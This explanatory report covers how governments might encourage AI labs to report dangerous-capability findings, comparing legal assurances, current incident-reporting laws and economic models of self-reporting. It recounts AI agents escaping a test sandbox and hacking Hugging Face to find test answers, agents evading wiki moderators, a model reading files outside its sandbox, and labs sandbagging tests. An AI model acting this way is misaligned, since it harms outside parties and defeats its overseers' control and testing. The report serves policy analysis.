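# Advance Regulatory Assurances and the Reporting of Dangerous AI Capabilities

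## What is an advance regulatory assurance, and what would a lab report?

An advance regulatory assurance ("assurance" for short) is a promise that a government makes, before it decides any particular case, about how it will treat a firm that discloses something. Such promises are old and common. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission write to firms saying that they will not recommend enforcement against a plan the firm has described. Tax authorities tell taxpayers in advance how the law applies to a deal. Environmental and antitrust agencies reduce or waive the penalty for a firm that confesses to a violation. In each case the firm knows something the agency would like to know, and may be keeping quiet because it fears the consequences or is unsure what they would be.

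Frontier labs ("labs" for short), the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a similar position. They run many of the tests that show whether a new model could do serious harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions whether AI companies will tell the government if they find evidence that their systems are "scary or dangerous". An assurance might make labs more likely to report such evidence. How much more likely depends on what the lab has to report, who makes the promise and what it covers.

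### An invented lab and its choices

Dunmore, an invented lab, is six weeks from the planned release of a model when its testers find that people of moderate skill can use it to carry out a serious cyberattack on a hospital's computers that they could not carry out alone. Nobody outside Dunmore has used the model, and it has harmed no one.

Dunmore can report the result to a government. It can say nothing and release the model on schedule. It can fix the problem without telling anyone, for example by adding filters that block such requests. Or it can stop running that kind of test, so that its next model yields no awkward result.

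Dunmore's filters would protect hospitals only from Dunmore's own model, and hospitals would get no warning about the next one. This quiet fix is tempting and isn't obviously irresponsible, but reporting the capability could help protect them more widely. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a developer learns, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure on its own. The developer tells a government coordinator, who passes the result to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA verifies it, and federal agencies then work with the developer, using the model to find weak points across several sectors so that they can be patched. A year later, a rival state attacks with a similar model and achieves very little. The scenario was invented to illustrate a proposal,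 and everything in it goes well.

A lab can undermine its tests to varying degrees, short of stopping them altogether. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists ways a developer might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on dangerous-capability tests. It could put little effort into drawing the capability out, give outside testers a weaker version of the model, skip the relevant tests, or leave out key results. It could also make the model unlearn the capability, which people inside the lab might see as a fix.

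Some jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, have rules on what labs must disclose, but labs' own policies leave them a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores those policies, gave one of them half marks for sharing test results. That policy covers models that pose an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and even then the lab only "aims" to tell the government and decides what to say.

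### How labs test for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability finding is evidence, usually from a lab's own tests, that a model could do serious harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. There is no standard list of these capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues take theirs from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

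Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models shows how a lab looks for dangerous capabilities, using four kinds of evidence. Automated tests set the model tasks and score its answers. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials measure how much better people do with the model's help. Outside organizations also do their own assessments. For some of this work, testers use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

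The finding was roughly like Dunmore's. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic published that judgment and still released the model, both as Fable, which is open to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk requests, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted users. It kept the same arrangement for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). So a finding like this doesn't necessarily stop a release. Often the open question is whether the safeguards are good enough, and a lab might well want an official answer to that.

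Findings are also less certain than the word suggests. Anthropic concedes in its system card that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model crosses the lower threshold, and treats it as having done so to be on the safe side. Two of the chemistry experts who tested the model rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a score of zero. In an outside review of the chemical and biological part of the assessment, MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to scale up its tests with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments. Staff at Dunmore could look at a similar spread of scores and honestly conclude that they had found nothing worth reporting.

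Vague definitions are a problem for any promise that depends on a report. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed volunteered that current definitions are too vague. O'Brien and colleagues expect that labs may flood officials with reports to avoid liability for leaving something out, or hold back reports that they fear will fall outside the legal protection. This is only a prediction, but it seems consistent with the usual advice of methodical lawyers that a vaguely worded promise protects only the cases it clearly covers.

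### Findings and incidents

A safety incident is an event in which a model has caused harm or acted outside its authorized limits. The same Anthropic document describes one that a partner saw during external testing. Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The weapons judgment, by contrast, is an assessment of what the model could help someone do.

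*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the two separately among the things labs might report, and groups near misses with incidents. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) likewise treats pre-release safety evidence and mandatory incident reporting as separate gaps in British regulation. Public records mostly cover incidents. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), the AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms, while a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also tracks latent hazards. The two can overlap. If Dunmore's model had broken out of its test network while showing what it could do, the lab would have had both a finding and an incident.

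An incident may already involve a legal violation, such as unauthorized access to someone's computer, but a finding usually doesn't by itself. O'Brien and colleagues note some exceptions. A model might infer classified nuclear information, which can be a crime to receive or mishandle, or confirming a capability might require doing something illegal, such as making a controlled substance.

Yet a lawful finding can still create legal risk for the lab. Suppose Dunmore releases the model behind filters, an attacker gets past them, and a hospital loses its systems for a week. The hospital sues, and before trial its lawyers can demand Dunmore's internal documents, including the test result. Dunmore will then struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. If it told customers that the model was safe, the test result will also make that statement look misleading.

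This exposure begins when Dunmore runs the test, because its files then hold the result whether or not it tells the government. A report does, however, give officials a copy and establish a date by which Dunmore clearly knew. Ignorance is not a full defense either, since courts in negligence cases also ask what a careful company would have found out. Kolt and colleagues warn that disclosure could increase a developer's legal exposure, and that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

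### Four kinds of assurance

A no-action letter is a statement by agency staff that they will not recommend enforcement if a firm acts as it has described. To request one, Dunmore would write to the agency describing its finding and its planned safeguards. An advance tax ruling is a tax authority's written answer to one taxpayer on how the law applies to a transaction the taxpayer describes. Dunmore's equivalent would be an official answer to a question like "do these safeguards satisfy the statute?"

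A statutory safe harbor is a provision in a law that protects a firm from liability for certain conduct if the firm meets stated conditions. A penalty reduction rewards self-reporting, which means telling the regulator about one's own violation or hazard before the regulator finds it. The table shows the usual American practice, though individual programs vary.

| Assurance | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Past or future conduct | Can it be withdrawn? |
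|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Agency staff, on request | At most the staff; not the agency's heads, the courts or private plaintiffs | Future: a plan the firm describes | Yes, staff can change their position |
| Advance tax ruling | The tax authority, to one taxpayer | The authority, toward that taxpayer, if the stated facts are true | Mostly future: a planned transaction | Yes, but seldom retroactively against a taxpayer who told the truth |
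| Statutory safe harbor | The legislature | Agencies and courts, and private plaintiffs if the statute covers their claims | Mostly future: conduct that meets the conditions | Only if the legislature changes the law or lets it expire |
| Penalty reduction | Usually the enforcement agency, in a published policy | That agency, often loosely; not other agencies or private plaintiffs | Past: a violation already committed | Yes for later cases; much harder after a settlement |

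Of the options in the table, only a statute could protect Dunmore from the hospital's lawsuit. This is presumably why Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbors in legislation, modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation, for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Penalty reductions don't fit Dunmore's situation either, because they apply to past violations and Dunmore has not committed one. It is worried about a release it has yet to make, and a promise about future conduct can turn into permission for that conduct.

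Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) raise that danger in *Frontier AI Auditing* for a related idea, liability shields for labs that submit to outside audits. They argue that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing" and leave almost everyone else worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented.

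### Use protection and immunity

Even if an assurance is written into a statute, legislators must decide how much protection it gives. Use protection means that a report cannot be used as evidence against the reporter, though evidence found independently still can be. Full immunity bars the case entirely, regardless of the evidence or its source.

If Dunmore reports under use protection, releases the model with weak filters, and the attack on the hospital follows, the regulator cannot use the report in court. It can still bring a case based on Dunmore's test logs, emails and engineers' testimony, if it obtained them independently of the report. Under full immunity for the release, the regulator could not bring a case, even if it had an email in which an executive called the filters useless.

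A drafter also has to decide whether logs count as independent evidence if the report led officials to ask for them. American criminal law has faced the same question with witnesses whom prosecutors compel to testify. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may still prosecute such a witness, but must prove that its evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony. A similar rule would protect Dunmore much more than one that only kept the report out of court. It would also make later cases harder to bring, because the regulator would have to prove that it obtained the logs without help from the report.

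Under use protection, a lab therefore remains answerable for what it does after the finding, which makes the arrangement attractive to the public. The lab is still exposed, though, because the files that worry its lawyers existed before the report, and anyone who can obtain them another way can still use them.

### The safe harbor for outside researchers

In AI policy, "safe harbor" often refers instead to a promise that labs make to outsiders who test their models. The best-known proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Labs' terms of service forbade much of this testing, such as getting a model past its guardrails, and the paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. It asks labs for a legal commitment not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow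 the lab's rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for such research.

Here the lab reassures researchers that it won't punish them, whereas a government's assurance to labs addresses the lab's own fear of punishment. A lab could grant outside researchers every protection on the list and still tell officials nothing about its own tests.

Companies have been slow to adopt these protections. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that few actively protected such research. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published standard protections for firms to adopt. Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for auditors, but with conditions and without blanket immunity. They warn against a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is held responsible for a harm.

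Governments also make promises to researchers. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne's framework builds on this policy. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and Longpre and colleagues observe that reliable protection from criminal charges may require a statute. They were also wary of loose wording in the companies' own promises. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so the researcher had to rely on the judgment of the company whose flaws they had exposed.

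## What must labs report today, and what followed when they did?

Three laws require, or will soon require, frontier labs to report to a government: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three deal mainly with incidents. A lab that finds a dangerous capability before release often does not yet have to report it under any of them, so early reporting of such findings is still largely voluntary.

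Federal law doesn't fill the gap, because the United States has no broad duty to disclose alarming capabilities or behavior that haven't yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Some general laws do cover certain AI incidents. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state also requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak, but neither rule would apply to Dunmore's test result.

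### The duties in California, New York and the European Union

The table gives the basic terms for incidents. It draws mostly on *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
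| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe in specified ways, or a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's, but a reasonable belief is enough | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable police or safety agency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
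| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is more |

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its "critical safety incidents" include deaths and injuries that happen because the developer lost control of a model, or because someone gained unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute limits to a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as through a biological weapon. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if it harms no one, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't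 happen in a test designed to draw it out.

The fines apply only to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The fine for a single violation can never exceed 0.2% of a developer's yearly revenue, which makes it a weak deterrent.

California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them through a records request. Officials may still share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The attorney general, who enforces the reporting law, can also receive the report. Labs therefore get some confidentiality, but no assurance that a report won't be used against the lab that filed it.

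New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. A law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says this version is closer to California's law than the first was and shares some of its definitions, but sets a much shorter deadline. The duty can also begin sooner in New York. When Hochul signed the first version, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that labs would have to act if they reasonably believed an incident had occurred, whereas California's duty begins only when one definitely has. The fines in the table come from Axios' report at that time, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

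A New York report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the lab was using the model internally, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guides. The state's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and private parties cannot sue under it. This gives labs only limited protection, because a hospital that suffered an attack with Dunmore's model could still sue for negligence.

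The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models, roughly those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice explains how to comply, and Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among its signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way. Under the Code, a lab has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must submit a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

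The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential material that labs send them. As in California, this limits whom officials can tell but doesn't stop them from investigating the lab. Fines can be much larger in Europe, where a lab with $20 billion in yearly sales could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### Would any of these laws reach a capability finding?

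Suppose Dunmore is large enough for all three laws to cover it, and the RAISE Act is already in force. Dunmore's testers have shown that people of moderate skill can use its model to attack a hospital. The model hasn't harmed or deceived anyone, so this finding is not a critical safety incident under California's law. It probably isn't one under New York's law either, since the definitions are similar.

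SB 53 has two other duties that come closer to covering Dunmore's finding. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of its models, such as the risk that a model working inside the lab escapes control. Dunmore, however, is worried about what customers could do with the model after release. A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and Dunmore's testers were using the model as a tool, so their finding seems to fall outside the definition. A finding about biological weapons, like Anthropic's, would fall inside it.

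Europe's rules go further. Signatories to the Code must assess risks that include offensive cyber capabilities. Their report on each new model, including the results of that assessment, must reach the AI Office by about the time the model goes on the market. If Dunmore had signed the Code, it would have to tell the AI Office what it found. But it could wait until release, and officials would then have missed the six weeks in which they might have warned hospitals.

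A lab can also bind itself through the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, because the state can fine them for breaking it. If Dunmore's framework promised to tell the government about dangerous findings, keeping quiet would be a violation. But Dunmore writes the framework, and a cautious lawyer would tell it to promise less, because each commitment could expose it to the kind of accusation OpenAI faced in September 2026. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

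### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious cases under the laws came in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. AI agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security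 incident on July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, then closed some of the security holes and resumed testing. By July 11 the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on July 16. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21.

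Whether that was late depends on the starting date. OpenAI took one day counting from July 20, well within any of the deadlines in the table, but about eight weeks counting from late May. OpenAI says the people who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. If so, poor internal communication caused the early delay, and no promise from a regulator would have shortened it. But this is OpenAI's account of its own mistakes, and the outside check on it was narrow. OpenAI brought in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, but set the terms of their review, and Fortune (2026) reported that the review covered only about a week around the breach.

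The first disclosure was also incomplete, perhaps unavoidably. A week later, OpenAI (2026) updated its original statement to add that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, plus a few more during other tests. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations by September 30.

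California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is plausible for the triggers that require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The deception trigger is more debatable, since the agents did get around OpenAI's controls, in a test meant to measure hacking rather than deceit. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

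OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be. The main AI safety law in OpenAI's home state did not require the company to report the breach to state regulators.

### The wiki and the visa applications

Outsiders also exposed the next OpenAI incident. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

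How long OpenAI had known is less certain. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. According to Fortune, the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found out and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but it's hard to think of a much better explanation. If they are right, OpenAI could have disclosed this incident and did not.

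Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Then, on October 8, it told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. On October 9, Anthropic published a report confirming several incidents without naming the systems involved, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

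The May application was submitted more than four months before Anthropic told the department about it. Anthropic may not have noticed the application at the time, so that interval is the longest it could have known without reporting it. Anthropic seems to have brought this incident to the government itself, whereas Hugging Face and the Nightingale researchers came forward before OpenAI did.

In response, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI), said that every lab must disclose and fix such incidents. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

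### How officials reacted

The consequences for OpenAI built up over about four months. In August Greg Casar, a member of Congress, sent the company questions, which it answered on August 31. Two days later Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because it left out the agents' logs, and said the information it did include revealed "significant security errors". A lawyer could use this exchange as a strong example when advising a client not to answer such letters.

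The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that Pennsylvania had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency and accountability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October. Around the same time, press reports described a widening Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

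On November 16 California, whose AI safety law had not required OpenAI to report the breach, sued the company. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, and that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports the claim that a lack of safeguards led to the breach. Dunmore's lawyers would fear similar arguments from the hospital.

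The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said that it had sent only the requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

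The EU may not have a strong case. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the incidents was an internal prototype it never meant to release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers' objection succeeds, a lab could have a serious incident shortly before a release and not have to report it to the AI Office.

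### Did the reaction discourage reporting?

Most of the damage to OpenAI probably came from the breach rather than from disclosing it. Disclosure hurt OpenAI only to the extent that it would have fared better by keeping quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. It might well have traced them to OpenAI, and a breach that OpenAI had hidden would presumably have looked worse in court.

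The wiki incident is the closest available comparison, because OpenAI stayed silent about it until others published. The exposure revived questions about how OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach, but no separate penalty for the silence seems to have followed. California was opening its investigation at about the same time, so it is hard to tell what consequences the silence had.

The labs didn't stop disclosing either. OpenAI sent many of its notices after the investigations had begun, and Anthropic went to the State Department a week after Duball reported the subpoena to OpenAI. This is only weak evidence against a strong deterrent effect, because by then reporters, researchers and several governments were looking for more incidents, and keeping one quiet was riskier for a lab than it would have been in the spring.

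OpenAI fired three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, which may make some other employees wary of talking to evaluators. One of the three had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the reviews of the breach. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators, so telling METR is legally riskier than telling the attorney general.

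The larger problem is that all of these cases are incidents in which agents left traces on other people's computers, while Dunmore's finding exists only in Dunmore's files. If labs reported five such findings next year, an outsider could not tell whether those were all of them or five out of fifty. So we cannot learn from the events of 2026 how many findings labs withheld, or whether the lawsuit against OpenAI made them withhold more. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and want California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Even if it does, the state will learn much less about findings than about incidents.

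The cases tell us more about who would have to make a promise for it to be worth much. OpenAI heard from a member of Congress, a coalition of states, California's attorney general and the European Commission, and reportedly faced the Federal Trade Commission. If California's Office of Emergency Services had promised to treat labs that came forward leniently, none of the others would have had to honor that promise.

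### Voluntary routes

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for labs handling incidents during training and testing. They range from limiting what AI agents can access to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They also include setting up a way for affected outsiders to report incidents to the lab, which might have helped the wiki's moderators. In the same month the White House task force was calling disclosure mandatory, so labs had conflicting federal statements about their obligations.

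The guidance covers much more than SB 53 does. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the lab. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, and the wiki posts and visa applications very likely do too. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The late-May message board would have been at least a near-miss.

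Dunmore's finding still doesn't fit the agencies' definitions, which exclude actions that an operator or an attacker directed. A model that attacks a hospital on a person's instructions falls under that exclusion. The definitions are meant for models that escape their developer's control.

Around the end of September, OpenAI and other developers also accepted a nonbinding White House framework of safety commitments covering internal oversight and independent audits. OpenAI's head of global affairs said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

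The voluntary arrangement that best fits a capability finding is an agreement between labs. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Dunmore's result would count as a capability of concern, and if Dunmore were a member, it could share the result before anyone came to harm. But it would be sharing it with competitors, and the agreement gives no government a right to be told.

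## Why might a lab stay silent, or avoid testing?

Since the early 1990s, economists have studied a simpler version of Dunmore's choice, in which a firm must decide whether to report something harmful it has done that the regulator doesn't know about. Their models explain fairly well why a firm with bad news might keep quiet. A lab can also avoid learning the bad news, an option that the simplest models leave out.

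### When does reporting pay?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the basic model. A regulator examines firms at random, and an examination always reveals whether the firm has committed a harmful act. If it has, it pays the full penalty. A firm that reports itself pays a different, usually smaller penalty, and the regulator then leaves it alone. If *p* is the chance of an examination, *s* the full penalty and *r* the penalty for reporting, a guilty firm reports when

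*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

Suppose the regulator catches one concealed violation in five and fines the firm $100 million. Silence then costs the firm $20 million on average, so it will report only if reporting costs less than that. If the regulator offers to halve the fine for firms that report, they would still pay $50 million, so they are better off staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell thought many real schemes had this flaw, because they offered only modest discounts even where the chance of punishment was well below 100%.

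A legislature can also penalize silence. Hit-and-run laws, for example, make it a crime for a driver to fail to report an accident.

The discount has to be largest where detection is least likely, and capability findings are hard to detect because they leave no traces on other people's computers. If regulators had only a 2% chance of learning about Dunmore's result on their own, and the fine were still $100 million, reporting would have to cost less than $2 million to be cheaper than staying silent. Labs also differ in how well they can hide their findings. Kaplow and Shavell note that some firms stay silent because they know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. A discount that suits the average lab would therefore fail to attract the labs best able to hide theirs.

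A lab that reports a dangerous capability risks much more than fines. A report could delay Dunmore's release and help anyone who later sued. It could also alert rivals to the lab's progress, which Ding (2026) models in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. If the delay alone would cost Dunmore $25 million and silence would cost $20 million, the lab might stay silent even if a regulator waived every fine.

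### Does leniency encourage the harm?

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, reducing the penalty for firms that report their own violations does not encourage more violations, provided that the regulator sets the reduced penalty at the amount firms already expected to pay. If the expected fine is $20 million, a firm that would gain $25 million from a violation goes ahead, and one that would gain $15 million does not. If the regulator then offers to accept $20 million, or slightly less, from any firm that reports, the same firm goes ahead but reports its violation, and the regulator saves the cost of examining it. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they prefer a certain bill for $20 million to a one-in-five chance of a bill for $100 million.

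If the regulator cuts the reporting penalty to $10 million, the other firm also commits the violation and reports it afterward. So the model supports lowering the penalty only as far as the expected fine, and doesn't support a free amnesty.

Earlier clean-up may justify a somewhat lower penalty for firms that report. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that firms that don't report clean up only when the authority catches them. If it catches one spill in five, the rest stay on the ground. Dunmore might quietly fix its own model, but hospitals would not know to patch their systems. A regulator might reasonably give up some deterrence to get those patches in place before an attack.

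### Choosing not to know

The cases so far involve a firm that knows what it has to report. Kaplow and Shavell mention exceptions, such as a firm that doesn't realize a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance, but they treat ignorance as accidental. A firm can also choose not to find out.

Jennifer Arlen identified one motive for such a policy in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). American law makes companies liable for many crimes that their employees commit at work. Arlen argued that policing employees reduces a company's liability by deterring some crimes, but also increases it by making the government more likely to discover the crimes that still happen, because internal investigations produce evidence.

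Suppose a company's employees commit ten crimes a year and the government discovers one. Internal audits would cut the total to eight, but the audit files would help the government discover two instead of one. Auditing would therefore prevent two crimes but double the company's convictions. Raising the fine could then discourage auditing further, because each additional conviction would cost the company more.

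Dunmore's test logs could hurt it in the same way. The lab's incentive to test is even weaker, because employees may behave better if they know that someone is checking, but testing a model doesn't change its capabilities and makes the public safer only if somebody acts on the result.

In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) study firms that audit their own compliance with environmental law and fear that regulators will use the results against them. They treat looking for a problem and fixing it as separate decisions that each need an incentive. They propose basing the fine on how hard the firm looked, so that a firm that searched diligently pays less than one that never searched.

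Regulators often can't observe that effort, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest substitutes: how the regulator found the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and whether the firm corrected it. For example, if the crucial evidence came from the firm's own audit files, a regulator could take this as a sign that the firm had looked for violations, and lower the fine. This would still let the regulator bring the case, unlike a rule that kept those files out of court.

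### When a duty to disclose reduces testing

A lab may also avoid a test because it fears how customers would react to a bad result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Buyers pay less for a product they believe is harmful, so a firm that can choose what to disclose will publish good results and withhold bad ones. Mandatory disclosure removes that choice, which makes a test less valuable to the firm, and fewer firms run one.

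A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a firm might avoid testing. Every buyer values a product at $30, and the product causes harm of either $0 or $20, with equal probability. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests can charge $30 after a good result and $10 after a bad one, or $20 on average. A firm that doesn't test can also charge $20, so it gains nothing by testing.

Suppose that under voluntary disclosure, two-thirds of firms test and those with bad results say nothing. Half of the silent firms are then hiding a bad result. Buyers can't tell which half, so they will pay a silent firm only $15. A firm that tests gets $30 after a good result and $15 after a bad one, an average of $22.50. A firm that doesn't test gets $15, so the test is now worth $7.50. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, where some buyers value the product more than others, a test still has some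 value under mandatory disclosure, but always less than under voluntary disclosure.

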